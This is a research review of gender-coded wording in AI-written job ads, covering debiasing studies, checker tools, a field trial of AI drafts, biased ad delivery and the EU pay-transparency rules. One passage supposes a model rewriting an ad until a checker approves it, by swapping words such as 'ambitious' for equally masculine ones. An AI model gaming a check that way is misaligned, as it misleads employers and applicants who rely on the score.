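Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) published the first detailed study, *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, before ChatGPT was released. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write ads for 15 jobs. One ad began by asking for a "handsome carpenter", which gave the paper its title.

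To choose the jobs, the researchers asked GPT-3 for the worker's gender 1,000 times per job. When it gave a gender, plumbers were always men and nurses always women, while artists and testers were split about evenly between men and women. They then used nine plain prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a plumber", to generate 5,400 ads, and collected 1,275 real ads for the same jobs from a UK website.

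The researchers scored each ad by averaging how often it used four kinds of words: Gaucher and colleagues' masculine-coded words, superlatives, words that other researchers had scored as gendered, and words that people rate as very pleasant, exciting or powerful. Feminine-coded words don't count in this score, so adding "warm" doesn't offset "ambitious". A cheerful word raises the score even if nobody associates it with men. The researchers chose these four measures because the measures tended to rise and fall together in real ads. They didn't find the same pattern in GPT-3's ads, so the score is less trustworthy for those ads, which it was designed to assess.

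The researchers also wanted the ads to read as if a person had written them. Three people looked at a sample of 30 ads from each group and guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one.

| Source of the ads | Bias score compared with GPT-3 and plain prompts | Ads that most judges took for human-written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, plain prompts | – | 0% |
| Real UK ads | −15.4% | 100% |
| GPT-3, prompts about bias or diversity | −1.3% | 3% |
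| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all the real ads | −17.1% | 95% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the least biased tenth | −41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the most biased tenth | +9.0% | 90% |

#### Why asking for an unbiased ad did not help

Nine other prompts mentioned bias or diversity. Overall, they barely changed the score but lowered it slightly for male-dominated jobs. Asking for an ad "without any gender bias" produced the highest average of all 18 prompts, at 0.063, compared with 0.059 for the plain prompts. GPT-3 sometimes just repeated the instruction, as in an engineering ad that ended "This is a gender neutral job ad."

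The prompt that worked best began "We are focused on hiring minority groups" and didn't ask for neutral wording. Its ads had an average score of 0.046, 22 percent lower than ads from the plain prompts. One ad included the line "If you are an artist of color, please apply!" That line changes the ad's content, and it may also lower the score just by making the ad longer. GPT-3's ads averaged 82 words with plain prompts, so adding 20 words that are on none of the lists would cut the score by about 20 percent, even if every gendered word stayed.

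#### What fine-tuning achieved

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. When Borchers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all their real ads, its output scored about the same for bias as those ads. Fine-tuning it on 127 ads, the least biased tenth for each job, lowered the score by another 30 percent. The whole project cost $362.84 in computing.

Part of the improvement has little to do with gender. After fine-tuning, the ads averaged 260 words and gave more detail on salary, duties and required experience. A salary figure contains no gendered words, so adding one lowers the bias score and gives readers useful information. This would explain why the least biased ads made better training material than the full set only if those ads were also longer or more factual.

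The researchers also used the same score to pick the training ads and to grade the results, as they acknowledge. The model learned to write ads that do well on this score, and another measure might not show the same improvement. The score also doesn't measure whether the ad makes sense. One fine-tuned model wrote an ad for a hospital nurse in Exeter when asked for a plumber. Another wrote an ad for an engineer "willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values", which could put off far more applicants than the word "ambitious" would.

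Borchers and colleagues say they can't tell whether less biased text attracts a more diverse group of applicants. Their study is also weak evidence about current models, which follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did. A prompt that failed in 2022 might work now, at least in removing the words it lists.

### Counts for newer models

There is less evidence on later models. In a student poster from the University of Vienna, Yanni checked 836 ads written by GPT-4 and 839 real ones against Gaucher and colleagues' list of gender-coded words.

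| | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ads | 78.5% | 7.9% | 13.6% |
| Real ads | 15.1% | 15.5% | 69.4% |

The share of real ads rated neutral, 69 percent, looks oddly high. An ad is normally neutral only if it has equal numbers of masculine- and feminine-coded words, which is uncommon in ads of ordinary length. If coded words occurred at random, 69 percent of ads would tie only if the ads averaged about 0.2 words of each kind. At the density Gaucher and colleagues found in Canadian ads, ads with that average would be 20 to 30 words long. The real ads on the poster were therefore probably much shorter than usual, or lost much of their text when Yanni cleaned the data. By comparison, GPT-4 could write up to 480 tokens, or roughly 350 words, per ad.

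The length of the GPT-4 ads can explain why so few were neutral, but not why ten times as many leaned masculine as feminine. GPT-4 did use more words from the masculine list, but the poster's examples include "analytical" and "decisions", so part of the imbalance may be false positives like those in ads for analysts.

Develop Diverse, which sells software for checking job ads, reports in *AI Bias in Hiring* (2024) that GPT-4's ads were 29.3 percent "more biased" than human ones. This figure corresponds to average scores of 40.9 for GPT-4 and 57.9 for humans on the company's own inclusivity scale. If the scale runs to 100, the same 17-point gap would make GPT-4's ads 40 percent more biased when measured by how far they fell short of 100. The largest differences concerned disability, neurodivergence and age, not gender.

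In an earlier comparison, Develop Diverse reported that ChatGPT's ads showed 40 percent more bias against women and 9 percent more bias against men than ads written by people. The company treats agentic language as a sign of bias against women and communal language as a sign of bias against men. Both figures may be higher simply because ChatGPT wrote more about the applicant's character, and so used more words of both kinds.

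No comparable count seems to exist for ads written by the models of 2025 and 2026. Recent studies of related texts suggest that the results depend on the task. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles and industries didn't differ significantly between women and men, but the model described women with more emotional and empathetic adjectives and men with more strategic and analytical ones. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found no broad difference in agentic or communal words between the German-language résumés that several models wrote for women and for men.

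Both studies told the model something about a person's gender. A prompt for a job ad usually names only the job, so any stereotype would have to come from the occupation. The results therefore can't show whether a current model would use differently gendered language in ads for plumbers and nurses.

### Ways to correct the output

An employer can try to debias a model's ads at several stages. Prompting is the easiest, because anyone can add "avoid masculine-coded words" to a request. Fine-tuning takes more skill and a set of example ads, but it changes every ad the model writes afterward. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024), researchers fine-tuned several models on text that replaced words such as "chairman" with "chairperson", and the models then tended to stereotype less. The replaced words name a gender, though, so the result may not carry over to words like "ambitious", which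 don't.

A developer with access to a model's internal workings can also intervene there. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tests this approach on two small open models. The researchers ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through the models and recorded which internal units, or neurons, responded most to each kind. They then switched off the masculine and feminine neurons while each model rewrote sentences in neutral form. Their automatic test counted words such as "he", "woman" and "they", so a model could pass by changing "he is assertive" to "they are assertive", which keeps the coded word "assertive". They didn't test the method on job ads.

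An employer can also have a second model rewrite the finished ad. This produces more natural sentences than replacing single words, but the model can more easily change the facts. The imaginary Harbor Ovens ad, for example, says the account manager will "work independently on the road". A rewriter that turned this into "work closely with colleagues" would improve the ad's score but misdescribe the job. An employer who uses a second model therefore has to check the duties and requirements again, and loses some of the time saved.

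#### Sampling a different mix of words

Word substitution is the most limited kind of edit. Hu and colleagues use it to balance an ad's masculine- and feminine-coded words instead of replacing each one with a synonym.

They start with two measures of bias. One is the difference between the masculine and feminine counts, divided by the larger count. An ad with seven masculine-coded and three feminine-coded words would score (7 − 3) / 7 = 0.57. The other measure uses word embeddings to calculate how much closer the ad's average word is to the masculine list than to the feminine one. The researchers combine the two measures into one score, *Y*, and estimate how much each kind of word adds to it:

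*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(strongly masculine) + *β*₂(weakly masculine) + *β*₃(strongly feminine) + *β*₄(weakly feminine)

The algorithm looks for word counts that make *Y* zero. It gives each kind of word a probability distribution whose average is the number of those words already in the ad. It then draws four numbers from these distributions and moves them to nearby values for which *Y* is zero, favoring draws that needed only a small change. A final weighting step corrects for the approximations.

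The following example uses invented weights, with *β*₀ set to zero.

| Kind of word | Weight | Original ad | One possible draw | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly masculine | +2 | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Weakly masculine | +1 | 4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Strongly feminine | −2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Weakly feminine | −1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Total score | | +6 | 0 | −1 |

The writer would remove two strongly masculine words and one weakly masculine word, then add one strongly feminine word. Word counts such as 1.3 have to be rounded to whole numbers, which leaves this ad slightly feminine. Another draw might round to two words of each kind, which would also take four changes and bring the score to exactly zero. The algorithm gives the writer only a target, so someone still has to choose the words and fit them into sentences.

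Balancing lets an employer keep a word such as "analytical", but the ad may then list a quality the job doesn't need, such as being "considerate".

A score of zero also does not necessarily mean that readers would find an ad neutral, because Hu and colleagues estimated the weights from scores calculated from word lists and embeddings, not from readers' reactions.

### Four checkers and 160,000 ads

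An employer could have more confidence in a neutral score if checkers agreed with one another. Mihaljević and colleagues tested whether they do, using the four tools they found on the German market in July 2020. Three came from software companies, and an academic institution offered the fourth for free. They ran all four on about 160,000 ads from three job platforms.

All four tools draw on the same body of psychological research, and several use the same studies. But they differed considerably in the words they treated as gendered, the scores they gave the ads, and the ratings based on those scores. The researchers found that every step in the software affected the result.

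Tools that check for gender-coded words can rate the same sentence differently. One invented example is "You will advise individual clients and handle all kinds of claims." A tool that matches the beginnings of words counts "individual" as masculine-coded and "kinds" as feminine-coded, so it rates the sentence neutral. A tool that checks grammar doesn't count "kinds", because "kind" is feminine-coded only as an adjective, so it rates the sentence masculine. A tool that checks only descriptions of the applicant also rates the sentence neutral, because it finds none.

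The tools may also check for different things. Some developers look beyond agentic and communal words and draw on studies of how women and men use small words such as pronouns and articles. Others draw on research on traits and behavior, which suggests that women may respond better to "you will lead a team" than to "you are a leader". A checker based on the list would flag both phrases because both contain the stem "lead".

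Mihaljević and colleagues point out that there is no set of ads for which researchers have measured, under real conditions, how much each ad deters women or men. Developers can therefore check whether their software finds the words on its list, but not whether those words deter anyone, so nobody can yet say which tool is right.

A better score on one tool therefore doesn't make an ad neutral, and the more closely a model tailors an ad to that tool, the less reliably the score measures neutrality. A model that rewrites an ad until Gender Decoder approves it could change "ambitious" to "hungry for success", which contains none of the stems on the tool's list but sounds about as masculine. Checking the ad with a second tool would catch some of these substitutions, but it wouldn't show how readers react.

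### AI-written drafts on a real job market

Job seekers read AI-written ads, and a large randomized trial shows that these ads differ from human-written ones in more than their gender coding. Wiles and Horton (2025) ran the trial, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, in an online market where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and copy editing. Employers offered an AI-written first draft were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but they didn't make more hires.

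*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version with slightly different results, describes the experiment in detail. In June and July 2023, 181,962 new employers began to post their first job, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them an AI-written draft. Those who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and the model wrote a post of about 100 words with a list of skills. About 75 percent of the jobs posted by employers who received the offer began this way. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most employers who used it accepted the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

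The following table applies the 2024 results to 1,000 employers in each group.

| | No AI offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who posted the job | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Employers who hired someone | 48 | 48 |

With the offer, there were about 109 applications for each employer who hired, compared with about 84 without it. The extra applications took job seekers time but led to no more jobs. In the 2025 version, the researchers estimate that job seekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved.

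#### Why more applications led to no more hires

The offer attracted some employers who weren't serious about hiring. It also led others to put less care into their posts. The researchers explain the second effect with a model of how precisely a post describes the job. In simplified form, if *N* people apply and each has a probability *q* of being suitable, the chance of getting at least one suitable applicant is:

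1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose 16 people apply, about the average in the experiment. If a careful employer writes a precise post, each applicant has a 10 percent chance (*q*) of being suitable, and the employer has an 81 percent chance of finding at least one suitable person. If a careless employer writes a vague post that lowers *q* to 5 percent, the chance of finding someone suitable falls to 56 percent. An AI draft that puts *q* at 7 percent would give either employer a 69 percent chance, which helps the careless employer but hurts a careful one who uses the draft instead of putting in the effort to write a precise post.

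The texts support this explanation. Posts from employers who were offered AI help resembled one another more closely than posts from other employers, by a tenth of the full range of the researchers' measure. The difference is modest, but the first group includes employers who turned the offer down. MIT Sloan gives the example of an employer who needs a programmer with at least four years' experience and knowledge of Python and Julia. The AI draft might ask for "an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering".

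An editor concerned about gender might change "go-getter" to "professional", but replacing words doesn't add requirements that the draft left out, such as the four years of experience and the two programming languages. Coffman and colleagues found that clearer requirements brought in many more qualified women, so this omission may matter more to women than the word does.

With AI drafts, job seekers could also no longer judge an employer's effort by how long and detailed a post was. Such a post used to suggest that the employer had spent time on it and was serious about hiring, but the model wrote posts of similar length for everyone. The median post had 88 words among employers who were offered an AI draft and 56 among those who were not, even though employers with the offer took 4.5 minutes to write a post instead of 8.

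Wiles and Horton report no results by applicants' gender, so it is unknown whether the AI drafts changed the female share of applicants. They do compare employers from English-speaking countries with others, and only the others received more applications per post. The experiment tested a 2023 model that had only a sentence or two to work from. A newer model that first collected the requirements, pay and hours from the employer might write a much more precise ad.

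### The comparison nobody has published

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned raw and debiased versions of model-written ads and counted the women and men who applied. The nearest equivalent is a master's thesis, *Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (2025), which used a model to rewrite ads and then simulated LinkedIn's recommendation system. In the simulation, the rewritten ads reached a more gender-balanced audience and still went to relevant candidates. The simulation covered who would be shown an ad, not who would apply. Some rewritten phrases also sounded unnatural or made little sense.

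Claims about AI rewriting are stronger than this evidence supports. WorkLife's *How AI can rewrite job descriptions to be more gender inclusive* (2023) suggests that AI rewriting could lead many more women to apply. The article cites data from the University of Pittsburgh and the software company Phenom on male-dominated professions, where women made up 16 percent of the people who viewed the ads. Among viewers, 52 percent of men applied but only 19 percent of women, so women were less than 7 percent of applicants. The data don't show that wording caused this gap, and nobody in the article reports testing a rewritten ad. Even if better wording closed the gap, women would be only 16 percent of applicants unless more of them saw the ads.

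Borchers and colleagues recommended measuring applicants' gender directly, but warned that posting fake ads to do so raises ethical problems. A trial of debiased drafts would avoid that objection if it used real jobs, as Wiles and Horton's experiment did.

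## Gender-coded words as input to automated matching

Gender-coded words could change who applies even if no human reader reacts to them. Job sites and social networks use software to choose who sees an ad, and some of it analyzes the ad's text. Suppose a site shows the Harbor Ovens ad to 3,000 women and 7,000 men, and one in 100 of each applies. The company gets applications from 30 women and 70 men. If different wording led the software to show the ad to 4,000 women and 6,000 men, the same application rate would produce 40 women and 60 men.

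Removing gender-coded words can change who applies through automated matching only if the software treats women and men differently and that difference depends on the ad's coded words, not just on the job. Researchers have repeatedly found that live platforms show job ads unevenly to women and men. It is much less certain that a word like "ambitious" affects the software, because the evidence comes from tests on invented or stored ads.

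### Neutral ads that reach more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, analyzed a field test of an ad for careers in science and technology. The advertiser wanted it to reach women and men equally, but fewer women saw it. Advertisers pay more to reach younger women because they are a sought-after audience, so software designed to buy the cheapest views shows the ad to more men than women. If 1,000 views cost $10 for men and $15 for women, a $600 budget split equally between them would still buy 30,000 views by men and only 20,000 by women. Replacing a gender-coded word such as "ambitious" wouldn't change those prices.

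Price can't be the whole explanation, because ads for similar jobs can reach different audiences. For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), researchers used gender-neutral text and pictures to advertise pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differed in gender mix, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and Instacart. They found a statistically significant gender skew in who saw the ads on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. To check whether keywords in the job descriptions were responsible, they reran the Facebook ads for software engineers with generic headlines and got similar results.

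The campaign group Global Witness later found the same problem on Facebook in Europe. It advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed with neutral pictures and wording, a lawyer in the resulting Dutch case told Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, and Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected it (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

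An ad's content can still influence who sees it. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list three main causes of uneven delivery: the cost of reaching each group, differences in how often groups respond to ads, and the platform's prediction of who will find an ad relevant. They cite an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed bodybuilding ads to an audience that was more than 80 percent male. The platform's prediction of relevance could in principle respond to coded words too. But the bodybuilding example concerns an ad's subject, and replacing "ambitious" with "motivated" in an ad for an account manager doesn't change its subject.

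Advertisers and platforms can also directly correct an imbalance in who sees an ad, without rewording it. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency whose Google ads for small-business support reached more men than women. They reduced the imbalance by splitting the campaign's budget so that some of it targeted users by the gender Google had inferred, without excluding users whose gender Google didn't know. US employers can't copy this for job ads, because the platforms don't let them target by gender. In 2024, Meta introduced a system for job ads that automatically brings the audience closer to the mix of eligible users.

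### Six language models as recruiters

Some matching software now uses language models, which could respond to an ad's vocabulary in ways that older software doesn't. In September 2026, two researchers at the Japanese company Recruit published *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a test of six small models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. They used 20 agentic and 20 communal ads, all invented. In one task, the model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a woman or a man. In the other, it played a female or male job seeker and rated its interest in the job.

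| Model's role | Gender in the prompt | Average for agentic ads | Average for communal ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Recruiter | Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Job seeker | Woman | 8.35 | 8.47 |
| Job seeker | Man | 8.46 | 8.22 |

As recruiters, the models recommended communal jobs to women about 0.8 points more strongly than agentic jobs. The difference for men was about 0.3 points and not statistically significant. In the table, women scored 0.42 points above men for communal ads and only 0.13 points below them for agentic ads. This suggests that most of the gender difference came from the models recommending communal jobs to women, although the researchers describe it as a penalty for women in agentic ads. The study had no neutral ads, so it can't show whether deleting agentic words without adding communal ones would help women.

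The ads also described very different jobs. One agentic ad was for a field engineer who must be "assertive with contractors", and one communal ad was for an assistant who looks after young children. When the researchers hid the job titles, the difference for women shrank only slightly, to 0.69 points. They conclude that the description mattered more than the title. But a description that mentions young children still indicates what the job is, so the effect may come from the duties rather than from words like "assertive".

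The prompt also gave the models almost no information about the candidates. It stated a gender and said that the person was looking for new opportunities, so only gender could make one candidate suit a job better than another. The researchers acknowledge that such thin profiles probably exaggerate the effect. Each average combines 120 ratings, which come from six models rating the same 20 ads. If a few communal ads happened to describe jobs that models associate strongly with women, those ads would affect every model's average, so the result is less certain than if it came from 120 separate ads.

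#### Why simulated job seekers are a poor substitute

When the models acted as job seekers, the simulated women rated the two kinds of ad almost equally, and the simulated men slightly preferred the agentic ads. The models did not reproduce the modest preference for feminine wording that Gaucher and colleagues found among female students in their experiments.

The researchers suggest that safety training discourages a model from giving stereotyped answers about itself more than it discourages stereotyped judgments of other people. Whatever the reason, the models' ratings are not evidence about women's behavior. A simulated job seeker doesn't need an income, spends no time on an application and has no current job to compare with the new one. An employer who tested ads this way could reach the wrong conclusion about whether wording affects real women.

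### Recommendations for 332,044 real ads

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave 332,044 real ads from an Indian government job portal to each of six models. For each ad, they asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. They then repeated the test with the order of the names reversed.

| Model | Chose the woman, original order | Chose the woman, names reversed |
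|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Reversing the order of the names changed Ministral from almost always choosing the man to almost always choosing the woman. A company using this model could change the recommendations far more by rearranging the prompt than by editing an ad. Only Llama 3.1 and Qwen gave similar results in both orders. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used Llama 3.1, the more balanced of the two, to study the language of the ads.

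Individual words predicted about half of the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman. Many of these words describe the work. The model favored women for jobs with remote work or morning shifts and men for jobs with travel or night shifts. It also linked "empathy" and "honesty" with women and "aggression" and "vigilance" with men. The table below shows how much several features of an ad changed the probability.

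| Feature of the ad | Change in the probability of choosing the woman, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asks for career counseling skills | +7.6 |
| Asks for writing skills | +5.6 |
| More references to women | +4.1 |
| More words about communication | +1.2 |
| More words about helping others | +0.7 |
| More words about power | −0.6 |
| More words about money | −1.3 |
| More references to men | −2.0 |

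The rows that begin with "More" show the change for an increase of one standard deviation. Words about power are the closest to agentic language. If they caused the difference, an employer who cut them by one standard deviation would raise a woman's chance from about 41 to 41.6 percent. Even this estimate may be too high, because the calculation for these rows didn't adjust for occupation. Ads for managers and security guards probably contain more words about power, and the model might favor men for those jobs whatever the wording.

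Explicit requests for a woman or a man, which appeared in about 2 percent of the ads, had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 90 percent of the ads with a request for women and the man for 87 percent of those with a request for men. Removing such a request changes what the employer says it wants, so this result doesn't support replacing "ambitious" with a synonym.

The model's associations also weren't a good guide to real applicants. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the words that made Llama 3.1 favor women with the words that went with a higher female share of applicants in the earlier study of 6.45 million applications in India, and found a correlation of only 0.16. An employer could therefore edit an ad to suit the model without making it more attractive to women.

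#### When the model sees a full résumé

Both of these studies gave the models hardly any information about the candidates besides gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) instead gave five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, 60 complete résumés in Japanese, changing only the candidate's name. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models scored the résumés an average of 0.16 points higher under a woman's name.

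This experiment didn't vary the wording of job ads, but it shows that a matching model doesn't necessarily put women at a disadvantage. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, while removing names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Hiding gender may therefore be more reliable than instructions for stopping a model from combining it with an ad's wording, although other résumé details can still reveal it.

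### Ranking ads by how neutral they are

Gendered language in ads could also help a platform make its recommendations fairer. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality* (2025), with 2,085 UK job ads in 14 occupations and 200 biographies for each occupation. They used two older language models, BERT and DistilRoBERTa, to rank the ads for each person.

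The researchers didn't start from a list of agentic and communal words. They changed each person's gender in the biography and measured which words in the ads contributed most to the resulting change in the ranking. They chose the 20 most influential words for each occupation and gave each word *w* a bias value *b*. If *f* is the number of times the word appears in an ad, the ad's neutrality is:

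1 − (sum of *b* × *f*) / (sum of *f*)

An ad with at most one gender-coded word automatically scores 1, the maximum. Finally, the researchers reordered the model's ten highest-ranked ads for each person, putting the most neutral ones first.

| | BERT, original | BERT, reordered | DistilRoBERTa, original | DistilRoBERTa, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the ranking, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
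| Difference in quality between women and men | 0.117 | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.087 |
| Places in the top ten that changed with the person's gender | 74% | 50% | 64% | 40% |

Quality here means how well the ranking put ads for the person's own occupation near the top. Reordering narrowed the difference in quality between women's and men's results by 44 percent for BERT and 37 percent for DistilRoBERTa. Training the models on a more balanced mix of women and men slightly widened it. After reordering, the difference for BERT had a p-value of 0.005, which is significant by the usual standard, but Kumar and colleagues say the results were no longer distinguishable because they had set a much stricter threshold of 0.001.

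The improvement in quality is surprising because the neutrality score uses no information about the job seeker. One possible reason is that each occupation has its own list of biased words, so the score may reveal something about the occupation. If so, the method might work less well on a platform with thousands of occupations. It also became less effective when the researchers reordered more than the top ten ads.

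The score would be a poor target for someone editing an ad. Suppose "aggressive" has a bias value of 0.8 and "targets" has a value of 0.2. An ad that uses "aggressive" once and "targets" three times scores 1 − 1.4/4 = 0.65. Deleting one "targets" lowers the score to 0.60, because the strongly biased word then makes up more of the average. Deleting all three raises it to 1, although "aggressive" is still there.

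### From tests to live platforms

Wording can also affect how many people see an ad without changing the mix of women and men. Dutta (2025), in *Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements*, used five simple text-matching programs to match invented résumés with nearly 470,000 LinkedIn ads. The applicant's gender was only weakly related to how masculine or feminine the recommended ads were. But one program, which matched résumés and ads by the distinctive words they shared, recommended a disproportionate number of feminine-coded ads to both women and men. On a platform with such a program, an edited ad might attract more women and men without changing the female share.

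In the closest evidence from live job boards, Kuhn and his co-authors found that women saw more stereotypically female jobs, but those jobs differed in duties as well as wording. No published study appears to have changed only the gender-coded words in ads on a live platform and recorded who saw each version, so the effect of this change on automated matching is unknown.

Platforms that want a more balanced result can use gender directly. LinkedIn did this in its search tool for recruiters, adjusting the ranking of candidates to match a desired gender mix, whatever words the employer had used. According to *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), the change nearly tripled the number of searches that returned a representative mix of women and men, without affecting LinkedIn's business results.

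## What to expect from correcting words in model output, and how to test it

Nobody has published a trial that removed gender-coded words from model-written ads, so an employer has to estimate the effect from experiments on other ads. Suppose a company uses a language model to write its ads for technical jobs, and the ads draw 1,000 applicants in a year, 200 of them women. The company is considering having the model replace the gender-coded words in every draft.

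### Three estimates for 1,000 applicants

| Effect of the edit | Women | Men | Total | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Share up four points, same total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 | 24% |
| Share up four points, same number of men | 253 | 800 | 1,053 | 24% |
| 7% more applicants, same mix | 214 | 856 | 1,070 | 20% |

The estimate of no effect rests mainly on two randomized experiments, both of which used ads written by people. Del Carpio and Fujiwara edited only Spanish grammar. Applied to this company, the confidence interval for their average result runs from about 186 to 213 women. Castilla and Rho varied gender-coded words and found no significant effect, but they advertised only one part-time job. If models use more masculine-coded words than people do, as one count of GPT-4's ads suggests, an editor has more to remove and the effect could be larger.

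The four-point rise comes from the single vacancy that He and Kang edited at an investment firm. Women made up about a fifth of applicants there too, so the starting point is similar. But the researchers chose some phrases by judgment and worked closely with the firm's HR team on the replacements, which a model working from a word list wouldn't do. Something else at the firm may also have caused part of the rise. For both reasons, four points is closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

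The 7 percent rise comes from the study with the strongest design, in which Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein ran a randomized experiment on 60,000 visitors to Uber's careers site. But they removed optional and superfluous qualifications, so the figure applies only if the company cuts those as well. The cut might work better on model-written ads if the model has added preferences that nobody asked for. The company could also lose some highly skilled women by making the cut, as Uber did.

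A reasonable forecast for replacing words alone is zero to about 20 more women applying, or a rise of zero to two percentage points. If the company hires 20 people a year, and women and men are equally likely to succeed, a two-point rise would mean one more woman hired every two and a half years. The 7 percent rise would give the company 70 more applications to read, but with the same 20 jobs, it would still hire about four women a year.

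### When one model writes for many employers

These estimates assume that other employers' ads stay the same. But a vendor that changes its model's default wording can alter thousands of employers' ads at once, and readers can then learn little about any single employer from neutral wording. At Get on Board, the Latin American job platform, editing an ad raised the female share only when staff had edited few of the neighboring ads.

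Del Carpio and Fujiwara also found that employers whose ads the platform had edited were no more likely to choose neutral language themselves in later ads.

So the company could measure a real gain this year and lose it next year, when its competitors start using the same model. No experiment has shown whether that would happen with gender-coded words.

### The European Union's rule on neutral ads

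Article 5(3) of the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, requires employers to make job ads and job titles gender-neutral and to recruit without discriminating. The Directive covers all public and private employers, according to the law firm CMS.

The European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women* (2023) explains that the rule is meant to protect the right to equal pay. Attracting more women is at most a side effect, so the rule could serve its purpose without changing who applies.

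A directive binds private employers only once their country has put it into national law. The deadline was June 7, 2026, but only five of the 27 member states had passed final legislation by late July, as Davies (2026) reported in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*. Spain became the sixth country with a law in force when *Real Decreto-ley 39/2026, de 17 de noviembre* (2026) took effect on November 19. The table below shows how much countries differ, based on Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* as updated on November 20.

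| Country | Status on November 20, 2026 | Does the new law require gender-neutral job titles? |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | In force | Yes, and gender-neutral ads |
| Belgium, French Community | In force for the public sector since January 2025 | Yes, and gender-neutral ads |
| Estonia | Recruitment rules in force since July | No |
| Finland | Adopted, but not yet in force | No |
| Germany | No bill published | No new law |
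| Sweden | Government does not intend to propose a law | No new law |

Estonian and Finnish nouns have no grammatical gender, which may be why those countries left out the rule on titles.

Article 5(3) doesn't list any forbidden words. The law firm Littler reports that countries are copying the requirement almost word for word, so national laws may not make it much clearer. A Spanish ad for an "ingeniero" is an obvious target. "Ambitious" doesn't name a gender, so an employer that removes it is probably going further than the rule requires.

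Spain's new law covers job titles but also requires job offers to state the starting pay, which complicates using it to test the prediction that a rule covering every employer has little effect on applications. If more women apply for Spanish jobs in 2027, a simple before-and-after comparison won't show whether they responded to the titles or the pay.

The Directive itself lets employers give the pay either in the ad or before the interview (European Commission, *New EU rules on pay transparency explained*, 2026). In countries that keep this choice, researchers could look for ads that switched to a neutral title but still didn't state the pay.

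### One ad revised in two ways

Suppose the company tells a model that it needs an elevator technician in Columbus with two years of electrical work and a driver's license. The model returns this draft:

> We are looking for an ambitious elevator technician to join a leading company in Columbus. You will inspect elevators, find faults and make repairs independently. You need two years of electrical work and a driver's license. An engineering degree and experience in customer service are preferred. We offer a competitive salary and flexible hours.

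The draft has four masculine-coded words ("ambitious", "leading", "independently" and "competitive") and no feminine-coded ones. The model has also added two preferred qualifications and flexible hours, which the company never mentioned. Replacing only the coded words gives this version:

> We are looking for a motivated elevator technician to join an established company in Columbus. You will inspect elevators, find faults and make repairs on your own. You need two years of electrical work and a driver's license. An engineering degree and experience in customer service are preferred. We offer an attractive salary and flexible hours.

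This version has no coded words, so Gender Decoder would rate it neutral. For the other version, the company keeps the model's style but corrects the content:

> We are looking for an ambitious elevator technician to join a leading company in Columbus. You will inspect elevators, find faults and make repairs independently. You need two years of electrical work and a driver's license. The salary is $61,000. You will work 36 hours a week, Monday to Thursday, and be on call one weekend in six.

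A reader can now tell whether she qualifies, whether she can afford to take the job and whether she needs childcare on Fridays. Some women will decide not to apply because of the weekend work, which they would otherwise have learned about at the interview. The new facts are just as useful to men, so they won't necessarily raise the share of applicants who are women.

A model can make the first set of changes without help, but most of the second set depends on facts that only the company has.

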